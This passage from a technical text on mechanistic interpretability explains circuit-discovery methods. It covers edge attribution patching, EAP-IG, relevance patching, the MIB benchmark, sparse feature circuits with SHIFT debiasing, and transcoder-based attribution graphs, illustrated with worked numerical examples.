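Kramár and colleagues also found that the gradient estimate can fail when a part's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose patching a head changes the score by 1.0 directly and by −0.9 through later modules, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is only 0.01. This is likely to happen to parts whose output a later module erases. To catch them, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results.

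### Scores for edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges. A module's input is the sum of what earlier modules wrote, so corrupting only the edge from module u to module v changes v's input by the change in u's output. The edge's score is therefore

(u's output on the partner prompt − u's output on the original) · (gradient at v's input)

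One backward pass gives the gradient at every module's input, and scoring each edge then takes one dot product. Edge attribution patching (EAP) averages each edge's absolute score over many prompt pairs and keeps the edges with the highest averages.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits researchers had found by hand. EAP recovered the known edges better on two of them, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. This is surprising because EAP only approximates the interventions ACDC carries out, and the approximation was poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains EAP's success by noting that the ranking of the edges matters more than the size of their scores.

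Plain EAP can't use KL divergence. On the original prompt, the model's output is compared with itself, so the divergence is zero. This is its minimum, so every gradient is zero, and so is every score. This limitation matters because KL divergence applies to any task and researchers often use it to judge finished circuits, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out.

Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, combines edge scores with integrated gradients. It runs the model on blends of the two prompts' embeddings, such as a vector partway from the embedding of "keys" to that of "key", and averages the gradient over five blends. Most of these blends give outputs that differ from the original, so the method works with KL divergence.

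In the threshold example, more steps bring the estimate closer to the true effect, but EAP-IG doesn't guarantee this. It moves the input in a straight line, while the activations inside the model may follow any curve and all change together. A variant moves the activation itself, but it has to treat each layer separately, so with five steps, a 32-layer model needs about 160 passes instead of 5.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods by measuring how faithful each method's circuits were on six tasks in GPT-2 small, instead of checking which known parts the circuits contained. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Its circuits of 100 and 200 edges contained only modules with no path from the input, so nothing remained after pruning. EAP had scored the essential edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer too low. EAP-IG avoided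 this mistake, and its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks.

Real patching still did better on some tasks. Its circuits for indirect objects quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6 when they used the logit difference. On hypernymy (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems"), EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, but the circuits from real patching didn't reach full faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues treat this result with caution, since a circuit can score highly by leaving out the parts that work against the answer.

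EAP-IG finds better circuits than EAP because its scores agreed better with real patching on roughly the top 50 edges, where errors do much more damage than they do among the thousands of edges that hardly matter. Across all edges, its total error was not consistently smaller than EAP's, and its ranking was less accurate.

### Relevance patching

Integrated gradients repeat the backward pass several times. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep to a single backward pass but change its rules. Relevance patching (RelP) multiplies the difference in activation by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among the parts that produced it. For transformers, the rules are:

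- Normalisation: hold the divisor at its value on the original prompt.
- Activation functions: write GeLU or Swish as x times a gate, and hold the gate fixed.
- Attention: hold the attention pattern fixed.
- Products of two branches, as in gated MLP layers: halve the gradient through each branch.

The paper's experiments didn't use the attention rule, and they used the halving rule only for Qwen2 and Gemma2, which have gated layers.

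Replacing the sharp threshold in the earlier example with GeLU, so that m(a) = GeLU(a − 1), shows the effect of the gate rule. GeLU multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The true effect of changing a from 0 to 3 is now 2.11. GeLU slopes slightly downwards at −1, so the ordinary gradient gives an estimate of −0.25, which has the wrong sign. Holding the gate at Φ(−1) = 0.159 gives 0.48, which has the right sign but is still far too small. Holding the gate fixed is exact only when the patch sets the function's input to zero. For the original function, max(0, a − 1), the gate is 0 at the clean value, so RelP would miss the effect, as the ordinary gradient does.

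The halving rule prevents double counting. If a unit multiplies 2 by 3 and a patch sets both to zero, the output falls by 6, but the gradient estimates for the two inputs add up to 12. Halving them gives the correct total of 6. If the patch sets only one input to zero, the output still falls by 6, but the halved estimate is 3.

To test whether these rules help in practice, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran real patching, attribution patching and RelP on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. The table gives the correlation of each estimate with real patching for five of them.

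| Model | MLP: gradient | MLP: RelP | Attention: gradient | Attention: RelP | Stream: gradient | Stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

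RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's correlation was 0.956 and the plain gradient's was 0.006, which means the plain gradient's scores were almost unrelated to the real effects. However, a few parts with extreme values can strongly affect a correlation, and some of this gap may come from the first MLP layer, whose effects plain gradients estimate especially badly in GPT-2.

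The results are less encouraging for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the comparison and the closest to those people use today. A correlation of 0.622 means that RelP explains only about 39% of the variance in the real effects of the model's MLP outputs. All of these figures come from one task. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from ten steps of integrated gradients, and somewhat more faithful when the nodes were single neurons.

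### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

These papers use different tasks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a shared benchmark with fixed prompts and partner prompts, a hidden test set and a public leaderboard. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, along with a small model trained to contain a known circuit. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset, which has an easy and a hard part. The benchmark tests each model only on tasks it can do, so it uses GPT-2 small only for indirect objects.

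A method must supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The benchmark plots faithfulness against size and takes two measures from the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit omits heads that lower the right answer's score. Suppose circuits with up to half the edges have a faithfulness of 0.5 and larger ones have 1.2. CPR is then 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85, and CMD is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. The excess over 1 improves CPR but worsens CMD, so CMD is the measure to use when the goal is to explain everything the model does on a task.

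The table gives some of the CMD scores. All the methods in it replaced activations with their values on partner prompts.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
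| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | Too much memory |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG with blended inputs first on average for both measures. Its lead over plain EAP is small, with an average CMD of 0.068 compared with 0.075 across the 11 model-task pairs. Most of that difference comes from the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5. Circuits made of whole nodes score badly partly because including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges.

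Real patching was best for GPT-2 small but poor for Qwen-2.5, which is surprising because the other methods approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest they ran it on too few examples because it is slow. Real patching also tests each edge while all the others are intact, which may not predict what happens when thousands of edges are ablated together. A learned mask avoids this problem by training a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge at once, with a penalty for keeping edges, but the learned mask in the benchmark wasn't the best method either. Another method of this kind, edge pruning, found equally faithful circuits in GPT-2 with less than half as many edges as ACDC's or EAP's, and it has been run on a 13-billion-parameter model, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

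CMD is a poor measure of small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to understand. By definition, half the score comes from circuits that contain more than half of the model's edges. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything with 5% or more, the method would still score about 0.03. We therefore can't tell from differences of a few hundredths near the top of the ranking which method finds the best small circuit.

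Later entries improved on these methods mostly by combining or filtering their scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports particularly good results from ensembles of several methods, which *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) explored, and from filters that discard parts whose contributions are unstable.

### Choosing a method and checking its scores

Real patching is practical when there are few parts to test. Patching all 156 modules of GPT-2 small on 100 prompt pairs takes 15,600 runs. In larger models, a researcher can reduce the number of runs by patching whole layers first and splitting up only those that matter. Mueller and colleagues could run real patching on edges only in their two smallest language models. Testing neurons or learned features at every position requires some approximation.

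A plain gradient is reasonable for a first look at attention head outputs with a measure such as the logit difference. It is a poor choice for the residual stream, for MLP outputs in many models, and for queries and keys unless the attention pattern is recomputed. EAP-IG is the safer default for edges and is necessary with KL divergence. RelP suits the residual stream and MLP outputs when several backward passes would take too much compute, but the Qwen2-7B results are a reason to retest it on each new model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes several kinds of method so that users can compare the resulting circuits on the same task. Because EAP and EAP-IG both rely on gradients, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between either one and ACDC.

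Some scores from any method need checking against real interventions. Kramár and colleagues patch each part in order of absolute score, starting with the highest, and remove the parts that only looked important. The sizes and signs of the estimates should also be compared with the measured effects, because the two can correlate highly even when every estimate is twice too large. Where they disagree badly, patching the activation a quarter, half and three quarters of the way shows where the linear approximation fails. Syed and colleagues did this for their worst outliers and found curves that flattened out, so the initial slope overstated the full effect.

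Parts that the estimate wrongly scores near zero are harder to find, because a researcher has no reason to patch them. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the low-scoring parts to bound statistically how much the estimate has missed. A simpler version is to patch 300 randomly chosen low-scoring parts, one at a time. If none has a real effect above the cut-off, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of the low-scoring parts do. In GPT-2 small, 1% of the edges is still more than 300, several times the number ACDC kept for the whole greater-than circuit.

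## Building a sparse feature circuit for subject-verb agreement

A circuit made of heads and MLP layers shows where a computation happens, but not which features those modules change, and a single head may have several unrelated functions. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024) built circuits from learned features, so that most nodes are directions with a strength. Their main test was whether a model predicts the verb form that matches the subject, such as "are" after "The parents". Most of the experiments use Pythia-70M, a tiny model with six layers and 512 numbers per position. Other researchers have since adapted the method to larger models.

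### Learning the features

To fit a probe, a researcher has to know which feature to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate features without labels. It is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce a model's activations at one place, and it writes each activation x as

x = Σ_i f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

Here v_i is the unit-length direction of feature i, and f_i(x) is its strength. The SAE computes each strength by applying a linear probe to x and setting negative results to zero. On any one token, most strengths are zero. The vector b is the same for every input, and the error term ε(x) is the part of x that the other terms don't reproduce.

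Training adjusts the probes and the directions to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

where x̂ is the sum without the error term. The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. Suppose x is (1.8, 2.4) and the SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could write x as 1.8 of the first plus 2.4 of the second, for a total strength of 4.2, or as 3 of the third. Both are exact, but the penalty favours the single feature. The directions need a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller.

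The penalty also makes the SAE slightly underestimate the third feature's strength, even though it has found the feature's direction exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss in this example is lowest when that strength is 2.95 instead of 3.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had already trained SAEs on Pythia models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They took a feature that predicts closing parentheses and looked for the features in earlier layers that activate it. Marks and colleagues say the resulting small circuit of features inspired their method.

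Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs for Pythia-70M, one for the embeddings and three for each of the six layers (attention output, MLP output and residual stream). Each SAE has 32,768 features, 64 times the number of activation dimensions, and was trained on about 2 billion tokens. The table gives the range across layers. The last column shows how much the model's loss (the average negative log probability of the correct next token) rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, which removes the error term.

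| Place | Variance explained | Active features per token | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 83–92% | 127–215 | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP output | 85–99% | 5–160 | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 54–108 | 0.24–0.58 |

An SAE can explain nearly all the variance and still lose information the model uses. At one point in the residual stream, the reconstruction explains 96% of the variance, but replacing the activations with it raises the loss by 0.55. At that loss, the probability of the correct token is typically about 42% lower. Marks and colleagues therefore kept the error terms in their circuits.

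Human raters scored how interpretable features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 33, random SAE features averaged 53, and the 30 features with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause averaged 62. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so a wider group might disagree more. They tended to describe features by topic, such as politics, and overlook grammar, such as plural nouns, which is a drawback when the task is grammatical.

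### From paired prompts to a circuit

The data consist of pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. There are four sentence types.

| Sentence type | Original prompt | Partner prompt | Verbs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | The parent | is, are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | likes, like |
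| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | do, does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | has, have |

The score is the log probability of the first verb, which is right for the partner prompt, minus that of the second, which is right for the original. It equals the logit difference because both probabilities have the same denominator. Marks and colleagues then built the circuit in four steps:

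1. Run both prompts and split each activation into features and an error term. The parts add up to the original activation, so the model's output doesn't change.
2. Treat every feature strength and every error term as a node, and estimate how much the score would change if that node took its value from the partner prompt.
3. Average each node's effect over the prompt pairs, and keep the node if the size of the average exceeds a threshold T_N.
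4. Score the edges between nodes in a similar way, and keep those above a second threshold, T_E.

As in attribution patching, a node's estimated effect is the change in its value times a gradient. For a feature, that gradient is the dot product of the feature's direction and the gradient with respect to the activation. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients to average the gradient over ten steps, because a single gradient underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream.

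Computing these gradients required holding the error term fixed. The error is defined as the activation minus its reconstruction, so if it were free to change, any increase in a feature would cause an equal decrease in the error. The activation would stay the same, and every feature would get a gradient of zero.

The score of an edge from node u to a later node d has three factors:

edge score = (change in u) × (direct effect of u on d, per unit) × (effect of d on the score, per unit)

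Suppose a plural feature u has strength 4 on "girls" and 0 on "girl". Each unit of u directly adds 0.5 to d, a feature that promotes "have", and each unit of d lowers the score by 0.2. The edge score is then (0 − 4) × 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4. This calculation holds all the nodes between u and d constant, so it leaves out any effect that passes through them.

Edge scores use only the slope at the original prompt, so like plain attribution patching, they can be misleading near a threshold. They are also averages over particular prompts, so a score of 0.4 on an edge is not evidence that the model applies the same weight in other sentences. The nodes fit the linear picture because an SAE can only describe activations as sums of directions.

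The method averages effects differently depending on the data. In these prompts, a given position plays the same role in every sentence of a type, so a feature at the subject and the same feature at the verb count as separate nodes. In ordinary text, positions don't correspond across passages, so Marks and colleagues add up a feature's effects over all positions in a passage before averaging over passages. This can hide a feature that helps at one position and hurts equally at another, because its effects cancel.

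### How much the circuits explain

Marks and colleagues tested the circuits on prompt pairs they hadn't used to find them, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value at that position. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, averaged over the four sentence types. When they ran the same procedure on neurons, they needed about 1,500 to account for half of the performance. Ablating a few of the feature nodes eliminated the model's ability to make verbs agree, even with every error term left in place, while getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds.

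The comparison favours features in two ways. First, its "neurons" include single entries of the residual stream, which nobody expects to be meaningful units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later controlled the same behaviour with about 100 MLP neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Second, it counts each error term as one node, although an error term contains 512 numbers. An SAE that had learned nothing would leave almost the whole activation in its error term, so a circuit of 19 error terms per position would be perfectly faithful without explaining anything.

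Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error terms. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely damaged performance and limited how much even a large circuit could recover. Removing only the error terms for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found the same pattern when they rebuilt the circuits with relevance patching. This fits the losses in the first table, since an error in the residual stream can affect information from every earlier module, while an error in one module's output affects only what that module adds.

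Marks and colleagues also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onward, because the early layers mostly handle specific words and the test prompts use different words from the prompts used to find the circuit. The scores are therefore not evidence that the circuit includes the right nodes in the embeddings or the first two layers.

### The relative-clause circuit

The circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated in most detail is for agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girls that the teacher sees have". To match "have" to "girls", the model has to ignore "teacher", which is closer to the verb. With T_N at 0.1 and T_E at 0.01, the circuit has 86 nodes, which fall into three main groups:

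- Number detectors respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. They are in the embeddings, the MLP outputs and the residual stream.
- Boundary detectors respond to the start or end of a relative clause or prepositional phrase.
- Verb-form promoters, in the last two layers, raise the logits of either singular or plural verbs.

These groups form two pathways. In one, features detect the number of the main subject and then promote matching verb forms in general. In the other, features also detect the subject's number, but boundary detectors help carry it to the end of the relative clause. There, attention moves this information from "girls" to "sees", the position where the model predicts the next verb.

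The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares more than 85% of its features with this one, so the model handles "that the teacher sees" and "near the cars" in much the same way. The circuits for simple agreement and for agreement within a relative clause share less with it. They consist mainly of number detectors in early layers that feed verb-form promoters in later ones.

The 86 nodes have a faithfulness of only 0.21. Marks and colleagues chose the threshold to keep faithfulness just above 0.2 and the circuit small enough to label by hand. The low faithfulness is consistent with the finding that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the performance, because that finding is an average over all four sentence types, and agreement across a relative clause is probably one of the harder types.

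The diagram shows only the strongest contributors. The model may also use features that are missing from it, since thousands of weaker nodes fell below the threshold. The other 79% of the performance could come from more features of the same three kinds or from a mechanism that doesn't appear in the diagram, and we can't tell which from the score. Some of the 86 nodes are error terms, which have no interpretation, so even the 21% isn't fully explained.

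Other small feature circuits have similar problems. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applied the method to garden-path sentences, whose openings suggest the wrong grammatical structure. Two of its circuits in Gemma-2-2B had faithfulness scores of 0.07 and 0.23. One in Pythia-70M scored 3.48, probably because it left out many features that work against the answer. Faithfulness close to 1 required many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma, far more than a person can easily label.

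### Editing a classifier with SHIFT

If people can interpret the features in a circuit, they should be able to remove the ones a model ought not to use. Marks and colleagues tested this with a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). A researcher finds the feature circuit behind a classifier's decisions, inspects each feature, and ablates those that seem irrelevant to the task. The researcher can then retrain the classifier's final layer on the original data.

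"Sparse Feature Circuits" applied SHIFT to a classifier that reads short biographies and predicts whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels didn't show whether the classifier was meant to learn profession or gender. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

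The circuit for the Pythia-70M classifier contained 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. One of those 55 was active on words related to women in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". The researchers kept a feature that responded to "nurse" and "RN". In the table, the gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the profession accuracy for the worst-performing of the four groups.

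| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data (oracle) | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly predicted gender. SHIFT removed nearly all of its dependence on gender without any examples of male nurses or female professors. Retraining on the same biased data then brought the classifier close to the oracle, and the classifier couldn't easily relearn the shortcut because the gender features stayed ablated. The features people chose worked at least as well as those ranked automatically by their effect on gender predictions in the balanced data. On Gemma-2-2B, ablation alone raised profession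 accuracy from 67.7% to 76.0%, and retraining raised it to 95.0%, the same as the oracle.

This is good evidence that some SAE features isolate gender well enough to be useful. It is much weaker evidence for the circuit as a whole, since SHIFT uses only the features and ignores the edges between them. The researchers also knew that gender was the problem. Irrelevant features would be harder to recognise if nobody suspected what the classifier had learned.

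Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality, with a language model in place of the human judge. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

For profession accuracy in Pythia-70M, the result in the table would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Karvonen and colleagues found that SHIFT also worked with a single SAE of a newer design that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. They ranked features by how much each contributed directly to the classifier, so they didn't need a circuit through the model.

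### Finding circuits without choosing the behaviour

In all of these experiments, a person chose the behaviour and wrote or collected the prompts. Marks and colleagues also built a pipeline that finds behaviours in ordinary text. It first selects tokens that Pythia-70M predicts correctly with a probability above about 90% in some experiments and 74% in others. It skips cases where the same pair of tokens appeared earlier in the passage, because the model could be copying.

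The pipeline then groups the remaining examples by what happens inside the model. Marks and colleagues tried several ways to describe an example, including its SAE features, their estimated effects on the prediction, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. They used the gradient to group 100,000 examples. The pipeline then computes a circuit for each group, using the negative log probability of the correct token as the score and zero ablation instead of a partner prompt.

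This produced thousands of circuits, and in at least two groups the circuit contained more than one mechanism. In one group, the next token is the next number in a sequence such as "Step 1 … Step 2 … Step 3 … Step". Some features advance many kinds of numbers and letters to the next in sequence. Others detect that "Step" came before "3" and copy the 3, which a later feature turns into 4. In another group, where the next word is "to", one feature responds to words that can come directly before an infinitive, as in "asked to", and another responds to objects that can come before one, as in "direct the user to".

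Marks and colleagues describe evaluating these groups and circuits as an open problem. They published the circuits without labels and annotated only a few. The pipeline therefore shows that feature circuits can be found automatically, but not that most of the thousands it found are accurate or easy to understand.

### Larger models and harder tasks

Marks and colleagues repeated the agreement experiments on Gemma-2-2B, using publicly released SAEs for all 26 layers. About 500 nodes explained most of the performance, whereas it took roughly 50,000 neurons to explain half of it. An annotated circuit for agreement across a relative clause had 223 nodes and, again, a faithfulness of 0.21. It contained the same kinds of features as Pythia-70M's circuit, as well as features that track whether a noun phrase is singular or plural. These tracking features stay active from the main noun to the end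 of its phrase, except on an inserted phrase with the opposite grammatical number.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found a similar sequence in Pythia-1B using neurons and a single attention head instead of SAE features. Some neurons detect plural subjects, the head carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb, and other neurons promote or suppress the correct verb form. The plural detectors respond about as weakly to singular subjects as to non-nouns, which suggests this circuit treats singular as the default. The paper doesn't claim to have found the smallest or best-performing circuit.

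Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) had to make more changes to the method to apply it to Gemma-1 2B in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. They studied prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", where the model has to infer the task from the examples. Scoring only the last answer often made features relevant to the task look harmful on the earlier pairs, perhaps because features that copy from the prompt mattered more for that answer, so they scored every pair except the first. They also combined each feature's effects over all tokens with the same role, such as all the arrows, so each node represented one feature in one role.

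The resulting circuit has two main kinds of feature. Task-detection features respond where the prompt has just completed an example of the task, such as giving an opposite. Task-execution features are active mostly on the prompt's arrows, just before the model answers. When Kharlapenko and colleagues disabled the detection features, the execution features stopped working, which is direct evidence that the two are connected.

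## Tracing one prompt through an attribution graph

In a circuit built from sparse autoencoder features, an edge that crosses an MLP layer passes through all of that layer's neurons, so its strength depends on the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. A test on that prompt can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames activate it in every sentence. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general number, but it doesn't show how much the edge mattered on any one of them.

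### From autoencoders to transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the MLP layer. An SAE reproduces the activations at one place, while a transcoder takes the MLP layer's input x and reproduces the layer's output:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i(x)

so the transcoder has to imitate the layer with few active features. Each feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector e (a row of W_enc) determines how active the feature is, and its decoder vector d (a column of W_dec) is what the feature writes to the stream. The number that enters a feature's ReLU is its pre-activation. If we hold normalisation fixed, feature i contributes this much to the pre-activation of a feature j in a later layer at the same position:

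z_i × (d_i · e_j)

The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, so only the strength z_i varies from prompt to prompt. When the contribution passes through an attention head, the product also includes the head's attention weight and OV matrix.

The nonlinearity remains, but it is now in a single ReLU inside each feature instead of spread over thousands of neurons between two features.

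Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which was which, and found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. In three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders damaged the models' predictions no more than equally sparse SAEs did. The comparison slightly favours transcoders, because the researchers tuned the learning rate on them.

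They also tried to work out what a feature in GPT-2 small responds to without reading any text that activates it. The edges into one feature led back to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in lists of academic citations, then confirmed this by reading the text that activates it.

Transcoders also gave a clearer account of the greater-than circuit, in which MLP layer 10 raises the logits of years after the start year. Several of the layer's transcoder features respond to start years in a certain range and raise the logits of the years that follow. A handful of these features recovered most of the model's performance, while many more neurons were needed to do the same. But adding the 24th feature, which raised the logits of all years about equally, sharply reduced performance, and even the whole transcoder didn't recover the model's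 full performance.

### Features that write to several layers

Models often repeat a feature from layer to layer. Because the stream vector grows, a model may have to keep amplifying old information to stop the normalisation from shrinking it. With one transcoder per layer, each repetition becomes another node in the circuit. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, reduced this repetition with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) is the real MLP output there, the features' strengths and the CLT's reconstruction ŷ(ℓ) are

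a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k)

JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The loss is

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖w_i‖ a_i(ℓ))

where w_i is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh levels off at 1, making an already strong feature stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty. This reduces the underestimation that an SAE's ordinary penalty causes.

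On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. The CLT merged them into features in layer 1. The average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in turn, which the merging hides. If the original model does this too, the CLT's shorter account is wrong about how the model reaches the answer.

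Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024. Substituting the features for every MLP layer gives a replacement model. The largest one for the 18-layer model predicted the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Many of the mismatches probably occur because small errors in early layers compound in later ones.

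### Building the graph

A replacement model that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt and call the result a local replacement model. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, normalisation divisors and MLP outputs.
2. Run the CLT in place of the MLP layers. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the CLT's reconstruction, and freeze the attention patterns and divisors at their saved values.
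3. Compute the edges between token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. The result is the attribution graph.
4. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
5. Group features that play similar roles, and label the groups.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph.

After step 2, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model. The error terms guarantee this match no matter how badly the features describe the original, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer the same way.

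### One edge

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge = a_s Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e_t

where the sum runs over the layers the source writes to before the target reads the stream. J(ℓ) is the frozen linear map from the stream at the source's position in layer ℓ to the stream at the target. It is itself a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either continues along the residual stream, which changes nothing, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the attention weight and the OV matrix.

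Suppose the source has activation 2 and decoder vector (0.6, 0.8), and the target is at a later token and has encoder vector (1, 0). A single head connects the two positions, with an attention weight of 0.5 and an OV matrix that copies vectors unchanged. The normalisation divisor is 1. The source writes (1.2, 1.6) at its own position, and the head adds half of that, (0.6, 0.8), at the target's position. The dot product with (1, 0) is 0.6, so the edge is

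2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6

A feature's pre-activation is the sum of the edges into it. If the target gets 0.6 from the source, 0.9 from another feature and −0.2 from an error term, its pre-activation is 1.3. With a JumpReLU threshold of 1, the target is active with strength 1.3. Removing the source lowers the pre-activation to 0.7, which is below the threshold, so the target's strength drops from 1.3 to 0. The edge of 0.6 measures what the source contributed on this prompt, but removing the source may change the target's strength by more or less than 0.6.

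### Pruning

Around a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. With these values in a matrix A, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

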